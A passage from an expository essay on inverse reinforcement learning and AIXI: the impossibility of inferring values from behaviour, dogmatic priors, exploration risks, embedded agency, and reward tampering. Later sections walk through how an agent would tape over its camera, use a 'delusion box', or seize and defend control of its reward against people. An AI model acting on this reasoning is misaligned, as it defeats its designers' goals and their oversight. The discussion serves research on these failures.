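If R rewards health and pleasure, then -R rewards illness and misery. On the reversed explanation, the dieter wants to be ill and miserable, but she is so bad at pursuing this that she eats, sleeps and sees her doctor exactly like a slightly weak-willed person who wants to be well. A helper who accepted this explanation would try to make her ill.

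Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its negative, but they prove only that the two planner–reward pairs have similar lengths. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the sensible version gets 1,024 times the weight, and a helper who trusted that ratio would nearly always do the right thing. But the ratio depends on notation. In a language whose basic instruction is "minimise the penalty", the reversed version could be shorter. If the two had equal weight, the average reward for every action would be 0, and the helper would have no reason to prefer any action.

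We can also add cancelling minus signs to a law of physics, but this doesn't change its predictions, so it doesn't matter which version a predictor uses. The two explanations of the dieter make the same predictions too, but someone who wants to help her would do opposite things depending on which one they believed.

### Other kinds of simplicity

Penalising slow programs does not reliably rule out any of the three explanations. The indifferent one runs the policy program only once, so it is about as fast as the policy itself. The perfectly rational one would ordinarily run the policy program once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it and the third explanation can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut.

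Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help either, since a reward of 0 is as simple as possible, and requiring a simple planner still allows the other two explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but others would remain, such as one in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

In practice, machine learning systems use regularisation, meaning penalties that discourage complicated models, rather than Kolmogorov complexity. In a note introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, though he finds it suggestive.

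### Looking inside the brain

In this informal version, Armstrong supposes that the observer knows even the wiring of the person's brain, and illustrates the problem with a machine whose program is completely known. The machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then presses a second one. The same program fits three interpretations. The machine may want to press the first button, and the switch coerces it, as brain surgery might. It may always have wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button gives it pleasure.

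A program this simple may have no preferences to find. The internal details of a more complex program could help reveal its preferences. In an example from an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. Her action is the same either way, but the programs that produce it differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program could therefore tell whether she wanted to win or lose.

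So two people can behave identically but have different internal workings, and someone who knows a person's policy doesn't know everything about that person. Evidence from the internal workings still needs interpretation. Alice's program has a variable labelled as her probability of winning, but neurons have no labels. A scientist who finds a signal that rises before the dieter eats cake has to decide whether it represents what she wants or a craving that interferes with what she wants.

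### Normative assumptions

People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they haven't learned from observation. They describe these "normative assumptions" as beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose finding a small set of these assumptions and letting a machine learn the rest from data.

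For the dieter, one such assumption might be that what a person says she wants when calm counts for more than what she does when tempted. This would rule out the three absurd explanations and the reversed one, provided the observer also assumes that her words have their usual meanings. But someone else could assume that actions are a better guide than words to what a person wants, and would then conclude that she wants the cake. Evidence that people who follow their calm plans are happier a year later would support the first assumption only if later happiness is the right test.

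Many biases could be efficient solutions to problems our ancestors faced, so evolution might help us recover values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The essay describes a different stance, whose purpose is to find out people's preferences in order to satisfy them. Successful prediction is a test of Dennett's stance but can't test this one here, because the observer can already predict everything.

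### What later methods assume

Most methods avoid the impossibility result by fixing the planner in advance. A common choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that people usually choose the better option and that worse mistakes are less likely. Suppose the dieter eats cake on nine evenings out of ten. In the standard formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^d, where d is the difference in their total value. Odds of nine to one give d = ln 9, or about 2.2 in favour of cake, so the method treats a regular lapse as a strong preference.

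*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes that an agent follows a fixed planning rule of this kind, and that an observer knows how actions affect the world and how heavily the agent discounts the future. The observer can then recover the reward function from the agent's behaviour, except for adjustments that cancel out over time, such as a bonus for entering the kitchen offset by a penalty for leaving it.

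The recovered reward function may still differ from the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits a noisily rational agent with some reward function. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person chooses this way.

Economists use almost the same equations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists attribute the apparent randomness to parts of the reward that the observer can't see. On that reading, the dieter makes no mistakes, and she had some hidden reason to skip the cake on the tenth evening. In machine learning, the term that produces this randomness usually represents a preference for varying one's choices. The two readings give the same choice probabilities, so the data can't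 show which is correct.

Such methods can still be very useful where their assumptions are roughly right. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumptions roughly hold here because drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and safely, and few plan one route but take another they later regret.

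Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the assumed planner is wrong, looking at perfect rationality and two kinds of noisy rationality. If the assumption is right, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does no harm as long as the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but it may matter in a new environment. The standard methods tolerate some errors in the assumption but are very sensitive to others. Even a mild error about how much the person discounts the future can produce a very large error in the reward.

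For example, suppose cake gives the dieter 1 unit of pleasure now and does harm tomorrow that she rates at 2 units. If she multiplies tomorrow's values by 0.4, the harm counts as only 0.8 today, so she eats the cake. An observer who thinks she multiplies them by 0.9 has to conclude that she rates the harm at no more than about 1.1 units, and so underestimates how much she cares about her health.

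*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers uncertainty about what an agent believes as well as what it wants. For instance, the dieter may wrongly think the cake is sugar-free and behave differently once she reads the label. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond noisily to an opponent. If the opponent plays each of two moves half the time, a player who values some reply at 2 against one move and 0 against the other behaves like someone who values it at 1 against both. Watching one fixed pair of strategies may therefore never reveal the exact reward.

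Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone is not enough and add known rewards. They train a model on behaviour from many tasks whose rewards they already know, so that it learns which behaviour goes with which reward and needs no theory of rationality. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal without touching the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards and 0 or less for methods that imitated the demonstrations.

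Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the method does as well as the available behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples and that the reward labels are correct. In the simulation, the rewards were known because programmers had written them. To train the model on dieters, someone would have to label each evening with what the dieter really wanted, and a dieter labelling her own evenings might answer differently in the morning than with cake in front of her.

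## Does AIXI's optimality show how an agent ought to act?

If AIXI does better than any other agent could, it seems an agent with a goal ought to act as AIXI would. Hutter expected in 2005 that AIXI would prove universally optimal. Researchers have proved only that AIXI does best on average, and that average depends on the choice of universal machine.

### The highest average

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, let V(π, ν) be the expected total reward that a policy π earns in an environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of π is

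Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(-K(ν)) × V(π, ν) over all computable environments ν,

where K is again Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count for more.

AIXI gives environments the same kind of weights as the measure does, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average reward. If the weights are the same, AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. Similarly, the fastest runner over 100 metres must win a fitness test that measures only that speed, but this doesn't show that the test is a good measure of fitness.

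Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

The measure also depends on how early rewards are weighted against late ones. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The trade-off between early and late rewards is then part of each environment's definition.

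### Other ways to choose

Suppose there are only two environments, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and three policies. A policy's regret in each environment is how far it falls short of the best of the three policies there.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Weighted average | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
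| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

AIXI's rule picks A, which has the highest average. Someone who wants the best worst case picks B, and someone who wants to minimize the greatest regret picks C. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the Legg–Hutter measure as an example of maximizing the average and point out that decision theory doesn't rank any of the three rules above the others.

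They do find near-consensus on a weaker rule, never to choose a dominated option. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Choosing a policy that earned 0.6 and 0.3 would be a mistake here, because C dominates it.

A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which sounds like a reason to act as it does. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments:

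1. Suppose policy R dominates policy P. Then R does better than P in some environment, so there is a history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions.
2. Build an environment that reproduces this history, then pays 1 forever if the next action is P's and 0 forever if it is anything else.
3. P earns more than R in this environment, so R doesn't dominate P after all.

The new environment is computable even if P is not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. For example, if P is to stand still forever, some environment rewards standing still. Pareto optimality, the one rule on which nearly everyone agrees, therefore excludes no policy, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to standing still.

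### What an agent never sees

As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring approaches the true value, but its estimates for the actions it doesn't take need not improve. Similarly, a diner who always eats at the same restaurant never finds out whether the one next door is better. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because they see whether it rains regardless of the chance they gave it.

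The choice of universal machine therefore matters more for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction. With machine V and its built-in shortcut, Solomonoff induction made one confident mistake about the next symbol, and seeing that symbol ruled the shortcut out. If AIXI's machine has a built-in false assumption about an action that stops AIXI from taking it, AIXI never receives a percept that rules the assumption out.

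Dominitz and Manski describe a similar problem in medicine. Nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment A would have done on treatment B, and repeating the same study with more patients doesn't supply the missing outcomes. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and 20 per cent of them are missing. Without further assumptions, the data can only narrow the average to an interval of width 0.2. For an action that an agent has never taken, all the outcomes are missing and the interval runs from 0 to 1. AIXI has to rely on its prior to choose a value in that interval.

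### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this gap to build a universal prior under which AIXI keeps following almost any computable policy. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the policy is "always pull left". The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, and the right one gives a reward of 1.

The dogmatic prior combines an ordinary universal mixture, which we can call the open-minded mixture, with a punishing environment. As long as the agent pulls left, the punishing environment gives every percept the same probability as the open-minded mixture does. If the agent ever pulls right, the reward is 0 forever after, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the open-minded mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to ending up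 in hell if it pulls right.

Suppose the open-minded mixture has correctly learned that the left lever pays 0.1. If we give values as an average per step, AIXI expects

left: 0.1

right: at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

AIXI pulls left. The next percept is equally probable under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. After a million pulls, AIXI still assigns 99 per cent probability to the punishing environment and still pulls left. One pull of the right lever would refute that hypothesis, but AIXI expects that it would lose nearly all its future reward by trying it.

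Leike and Hutter prove this for any computable policy and any ε above zero. AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward under the open-minded mixture is more than ε. If the left lever almost stopped giving reward, AIXI would have little to lose and might try the right one.

AIXI cannot learn to pull the right lever by watching somebody else pull it and grow rich. As long as AIXI pulls left, the punishing environment and the open-minded mixture give the same predictions for everything AIXI observes, including other people's winnings. They differ only in what happens when AIXI itself stops pulling left.

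The dogmatic prior is still a good basis for prediction. It gives every sequence of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that the open-minded mixture gives it, whatever actions the agent takes. By the dominance argument, its total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most log2(200), or about 7.6 bits. That difference is negligible over a forecaster's lifetime, but the agent at the levers loses 0.9 at every step.

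In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error. If its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows that policy and does worse than random guessing.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also constructs an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime and two possible actions. The universal Turing machine that defines this prior reads a string of bits, one for each step, that determines whether to swap the effects of the two actions at that step. All such strings have equal weight, so each action is as likely to have one effect as the other, and every policy has the same expected reward. AIXI then has no reason to prefer either action.

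### Rigging the test

These priors also affect the intelligence measure. If we keep the original measure but give AIXI a dogmatic prior, we can make it follow a policy that scores close to the lowest possible value. We can also leave AIXI unchanged and alter the measure. Suppose AIXI goes left first, and we put 99 per cent of the measure's weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after a first move left and 1 forever after a first move right. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter prove that, with some universal machine, doing nothing gets a nearly perfect score.

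*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) allows that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for artificial intelligence, but concludes that it is a relative theory because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also warns that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

### Looking for a natural machine

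A defender of AIXI can reply that the dogmatic prior is contrived and that a natural machine would not give so much weight to environments that send the agent to hell. Leike and Hutter agree that machines that do so should count as unnatural, but it is hard to find a test that excludes them.

For prediction, Rathmanner and Hutter suggested testing whether a machine has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. The dogmatic machine can pass this test, because its interpreter mainly has to describe the policy, and "always pull left" is short. We could also require the reverse, a short interpreter for the reference machine on the machine under test. The dogmatic machine passes this test too, since with ε = 0.01 it needs only about 7 bits. The indifference prior can fail the reverse test for a long-lived agent, because the interpreter may need as many bits as the lifetime has steps.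 Both tests still need an agreed reference machine.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a particular universal machine. He considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another and looked for a stable set of probabilities over them that could serve as a neutral starting point, but no such set exists.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This would base the agent's starting beliefs on experience, although the data would still include only the results of actions someone had taken. Genewein and colleagues defend the preference for simple environments as mathematically motivated, whereas Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more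 likely to be real.

### When AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can also miss better options without a prior designed to mislead it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and divides the rest among all the possible starting steps. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

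At the start, trying the second action once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the second action will never give any, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops trying for good, so if the second action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, it never finds out.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy from its present position. The strong version requires the difference between the two values to tend to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of the difference's average over time. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard. Laurent Orseau proved that it doesn't, whatever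 its universal prior. Orseau attributed this to the "good enough" effect, in which a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Researchers have therefore designed agents that explore more. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. At the levers, about one pick in a hundred would come from the open-minded mixture. Some of those picks would favour the right lever, and a single pull would disprove the threat of hell. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected shortfall of a Thompson sampling agent tends to zero in every environment it considers possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent called Inq,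 which explores more often when it expects to learn more, meets the strong standard in all computable environments if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

These guarantees hold for any universal prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that if an agent eventually comes close to optimal in every environment of a class, it also comes close to optimal for a mixture of them, and AIXI's own standard is optimality for such a mixture. The reverse is false, since AIXI is optimal for its mixture and can still miss the better lever forever.

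### The price of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent caught in a trap it cannot escape is therefore optimal, because nothing it could do would help. To meet the standard, an agent also has to explore every potential trap, in case one leads to high reward.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem, assuming that the real environment never offers near-perfect rewards forever. Suppose a strongly optimal agent keeps returning to a cliff but jumps only a finite number of times. Then some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives perfect rewards forever after the next jump. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop jumping. More generally, if the opportunity to try a computable course of action keeps recurring, the agent must try it again and again.

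If each attempt carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7 per cent, and it tends to zero with further attempts. The agent is therefore certain either to destroy itself or to lose the chance to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

The paper's three authors think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. If they are right about AIXI, its failure to be asymptotically optimal doesn't prove that it acts badly, and an agent that is asymptotically optimal may be reckless.

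The standard also doesn't limit mistakes in any finite period, so an agent could waste its first million years and still meet it.

### Guarantees that assume more

We can prove better guarantees if we assume that mistakes aren't permanent. Leike's thesis shows that if an agent can always recover nearly all the value it has lost, and its discounting meets some technical conditions, Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero. Without the recoverability assumption, no agent has this guarantee. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that picks the left door loses everything if the reward is behind the right one. In the real world, some mistakes can't be undone, such as falling off a cliff or swallowing poison, so the assumption is a substantial descriptive claim.

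Cohen and colleagues still allow for dangerous environments but set a weaker goal. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. Its exploration avoids reckless experiments only if the mentor avoids them. The designer of a surgical robot might choose an experienced surgeon as the mentor, but someone has to decide which mentors to trust. Mentee also isn't guaranteed to discover a better treatment that no surgeon has tried.

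### A norm for agents who already share AIXI's premises

AIXI's optimality supports only a conditional norm. An agent ought to choose the action that AIXI would choose if it ought to maximise its expected total reward, if the universal prior on a given machine represents the beliefs it ought to act on, and if the designer has defined the rewards and the horizon so that they represent what the agent ought to pursue. The optimality theorem does not establish any of these conditions. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory takes the decision maker's preferences as given, even when observers find them unethical.

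The dogmatic agent at the levers obeys this norm if its prior counts as acceptable. To say that it ought to pull the right-hand lever, we have to criticise the prior. We could say that no agent ought to give 99 per cent of its belief to an untested threat, which is a normative assumption about rationality. Or we could make the descriptive claim that trying something new rarely leads to eternal punishment, and cite all the levers that people have pulled without harm. The dogmatic agent can accept all these reports and still pull the left-hand lever, because its prior predicts punishment only for its own disobedience, and it has never disobeyed.

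## Which criticisms of AIXI concern its beliefs, and which its goals?

Critics have warned that AIXI might destroy its own computer, seize control of its reward signal, or trust forecasts that reasoners inside its hypotheses have rigged. To tell whether a criticism concerns AIXI's beliefs or its goals, we can imagine correcting its forecasts and leaving its rewards alone. The criticism concerns its beliefs if AIXI would then behave well, and its goals if it would behave just as badly or worse.

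### An anvil on its own head

In an example from the writer Rob Bensinger, someone finds a computer powerful enough to run AIXI, puts it in a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. The robot does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments, and it then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

AIXI might do this because all its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside, which come from AIXI's formula whatever happens in the program. A hypothesis can include the robot's head and the computer inside it, but not the fact that this computer calculates AIXI's choices. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast an agent that acts on its environment from outside with one that is part of it. The second kind is smaller than its environment, so it can't store a detailed model of the whole, and its own choice is part of the world it is trying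 to predict.

AIXI is also incomputable, but its hypotheses are all programs, so no evidence could lead it to a hypothesis that contains a complete AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, it can't consider other AIXI agents in its environment.

AIXI can expect its percepts to end, because some of its programs stop printing. Bensinger objects that it has no reason to expect them to end when the anvil falls. Suppose the shortest program that fits the robot's history keeps printing after the anvil falls, and an instruction to stop at that point takes 20 more bits. The longer program then has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and nothing in the robot's history favours it, because the robot has never seen its percepts stop.

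The anvil criticism concerns AIXI's beliefs. An AIXI that correctly predicted the anvil's effect would leave the anvil alone, provided its rewards are never negative and it expects some positive ones in the future.

### Teaching the robot with pain

One proposal is to lower the robot's reward whenever it risks damage. AIXI doesn't need a description of its body, because sensors can send the low rewards and AIXI will learn to predict them. It should also generalise well. After eight dangerous objects have brought low rewards, it will probably predict a low reward from a ninth.

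Bensinger replies that this teaches the robot to expect small, temporary punishments, which may not be enough to deter it. Suppose the robot loses 5 units of reward for going over a cliff, but sees a 1 per cent chance of a 1,000-unit reward at the bottom. If it otherwise expects to carry on as before, its expected gain from jumping is 10 - 5 = 5 units, so it jumps. The robot may also notice that punishments come only when a supervisor reaches for a button, and infer that the cliff brings no punishment when the supervisor is away. That inference is correct, but the robot can make it without learning that the fall would destroy it.

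An AIXI researcher who answered Bensinger anonymously said that any learner, including a child, can fail to foresee a danger it has never encountered. On this view, there is no important difference between death and seeing a black screen while receiving the worst reward forever, which AIXI can predict. AIXI can also learn about many kinds of damage. For example, a program can describe an environment in which a fault after step 718 makes the robot's left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right one.

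Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, compares AIXI with people in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025). People survived for thousands of years while thinking of their minds as separate from their bodies, and Wyeth suggests that evolution made up for this mistake with patches such as pain. The comparison supports the proposal, but it also shows how much depends on the patch, since people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. A robot's designer would have to decide in advance what should hurt. Making the robot's goal include avoiding pain would therefore compensate for a gap in its beliefs, but only for dangers like those the designer foresaw.

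### Learning from brain surgery

Wyeth has also proposed a change to AIXI's beliefs. In this version, the agent ignores its record of past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step, given its percepts. It can then compare these choices with what it sees its body do. Suppose engineers harmlessly interfere with the robot's computer, and the robot's arm moves left when the agent calculates that it would have chosen to move it right. The agent learns that events inside the computer can override its choices. It can then infer that crushing the computer might override them permanently, and avoid the anvil.

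Wyeth proves that if a computable process sometimes alters this agent's actions, the agent receives percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary AIXI would in an environment that included the alterations. The argument extending this result to anvils is informal, and assumes that engineers can first interfere safely and that the agent draws the right conclusion from what they do. Even then, the agent believes only that the computer can interfere with its choices, not that the computer produces them.

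The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried that AIXI might learn too much about its computer. It could conclude that the machine determines everything the robot does, that its own choices have no effect, and that only far-fetched possibilities are worth acting on. Wyeth replies that AIXI's programs receive its actions as a free input. The hypothesis that the robot's arm does what AIXI chooses therefore takes very few bits, whereas a physical explanation has to calculate every choice. Even if AIXI gave some probability to its choices having no effect, that possibility would add the same amount to the value of every action, so it couldn't change which action is best.

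Critics also object that AIXI can't understand how better hardware would improve its own thinking. Wyeth agrees that AIXI doesn't model a self-improving machine, but replies that an optimal intelligence doesn't need to improve. This works as a defense of AIXI as an ideal, but it doesn't help anyone building an approximation, which would benefit greatly from a faster computer.

### Predicting one's own actions

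A more direct way to put the agent inside its world is to let the predictor treat actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two programs. In the first, the agent presses a button 90 per cent of the time, and pressing gives a reward of 1. In the second, it presses the button 10 per cent of the time, and pressing gives a reward of 0. Not pressing gives a reward of 0.6 in both.

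Ordinary AIXI's choice doesn't change the programs' weights, so it values pressing the button at 0.5 and doesn't press. Joint AIXI considers what it would believe after pressing. The first program gave pressing nine times the probability that the second did, so pressing would raise the first program's weight to 0.9. Joint AIXI therefore values pressing at 0.9 and presses the button.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictor on a simple environment where the reward equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of the reward, and its total log loss grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total log loss stays bounded because one of its predictor's short programs copies the action. Joint AIXI's predictor has the same weakness that M had with pairs of repeated bits, and rescaling again helps. The rescaled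 predictor eventually learns any computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

The failure may never matter in practice. In the proof, an adversary chooses the harmful sequences of actions, which are incomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. Their theorems also don't establish whether either kind of AIXI would drop an anvil on itself.

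They regard an older variant, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach. It uses an idealised device, the reflective oracle, to put the agent and its hypotheses at the same level of computability, so the agent can be one of the things it predicts. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would judge a chance to improve itself.

### Universes that contain the agent

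*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", which are hypotheses about how the agent and everything around it will behave. The agent therefore has to learn about itself as well as its surroundings. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet, because when two agents predict each other, adding the first agent's behaviour to the second's hypotheses can change how the second behaves, and that new behaviour may fall outside the first agent's hypotheses. The paper proves that a predictor exists that avoids this problem and covers all computable universes, as well as universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

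The new model also leads to different choices. Suppose two copies of an agent each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Classical game theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other copy does. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its copy will make the same choice. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it expects

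cooperating: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

The agent therefore cooperates. Universes with similar agents also have shorter descriptions, since the same code can describe several of them, so an agent that prefers short programs tends to expect such similarities.

Better beliefs alone don't settle this choice. Someone who recommends defecting can accept the 90 per cent forecast and reply that choosing to cooperate won't make the copy cooperate. The two sides disagree about a practical norm, namely whether an agent ought to act on what its choice would cause or on what it would reveal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that an agent that is part of its world ought to count what its choice reveals. The criticism that AIXI stands outside its world is therefore mainly about belief, but correcting the flaw also requires deciding how an agent ought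 to choose.

### The floor and the camera

AIXI predicts rewards as it predicts its other percepts, and different explanations can fit the same rewards. Suppose a robot's reward depends on how clean the floor looks through a camera. As long as the robot cleans the floor and leaves the camera alone, "the reward depends on the floor" and "the reward depends on the camera image" make the same predictions. Their predictions would differ if the robot taped a photograph of a spotless floor over the lens.

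The robot has 100 steps left, and cleaning gives a reward of 0.8 per step, or 80 in total. Suppose it spends one step taping up the photograph. If the reward depends on the camera image, the robot gets 1 at every step, or 100 in total. If the reward depends on the floor, it gets nothing for that step and then goes back to cleaning, for a total of 79.2. The experiment is worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that the reward depends on the camera image is more than about 4 per cent. With 1,000 steps left, 0.4 per cent is enough.

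In this case, "the reward follows the camera" is true. A robot with worse beliefs might never find this out and would go on cleaning, whereas a perfect predictor would use the tape on the first day. Unlike the man in Hume's example, who was wrong about the fruit, the perfect predictor has made no factual error. The criticism concerns its goal, because the designer wanted a clean floor but gave the agent a number to maximise.

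Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in 2011 with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. They considered four agents based on AIXI, which could all have the same prior but have different goals. The first maximises reward, so it uses the box to show itself the highest reward. The second tries to reach a goal that its designer has defined in terms of the agent's observations, so it shows itself the right observation. The third tries to predict its percepts correctly, and the box can make them trivially easy to predict. Only the fourth, which tries to learn about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from percepts it has written itself.

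In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) extend the argument beyond AIXI. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera pointed at the box sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can test what the reward follows by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Their conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, depends on these assumptions:

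- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its rewards.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when an experiment is worth its cost.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- The experiment is cheap.
- Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it control of the reward.
- It can outplay people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

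They expect the result to be catastrophic. After taking control, the agent could still lose it, for example if somebody moved the camera. It could always use more energy and materials to make that less likely, and people need those resources too.

None of these assumptions is about what the agent ought to do, and a designer can try to make any of them false. An agent that only imitates people doesn't plan for reward, and one that ignores everything beyond the next few minutes has little to gain from a long struggle over a camera. A strong bias towards "the reward follows the floor" would also help, because it would keep the agent from trying the action the designer fears, much as the dogmatic prior kept an agent from pulling the better lever.

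The anonymous AIXI researcher relied on a similar idea. AIXI isn't guaranteed to explore everything, so its teachers can punish early attempts to tamper with the signal until it no longer thinks tampering is worth trying. The researcher conceded that this might be very hard to keep up for long. The punishment also protects the camera only while the agent is wrong or unsure about the results of tampering.

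### Goals that don't depend on the signal

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should learn what to value. The designer supplies a set of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability based on what has happened. The agent then maximises expected utility over all of them.

Suppose the cleaning robot gives a probability of 90 per cent to a utility function that measures the floor, and 10 per cent to one that measures the camera image. Cleaning scores 0.8 on both. Taping up the photograph scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so

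cleaning: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8

taping: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

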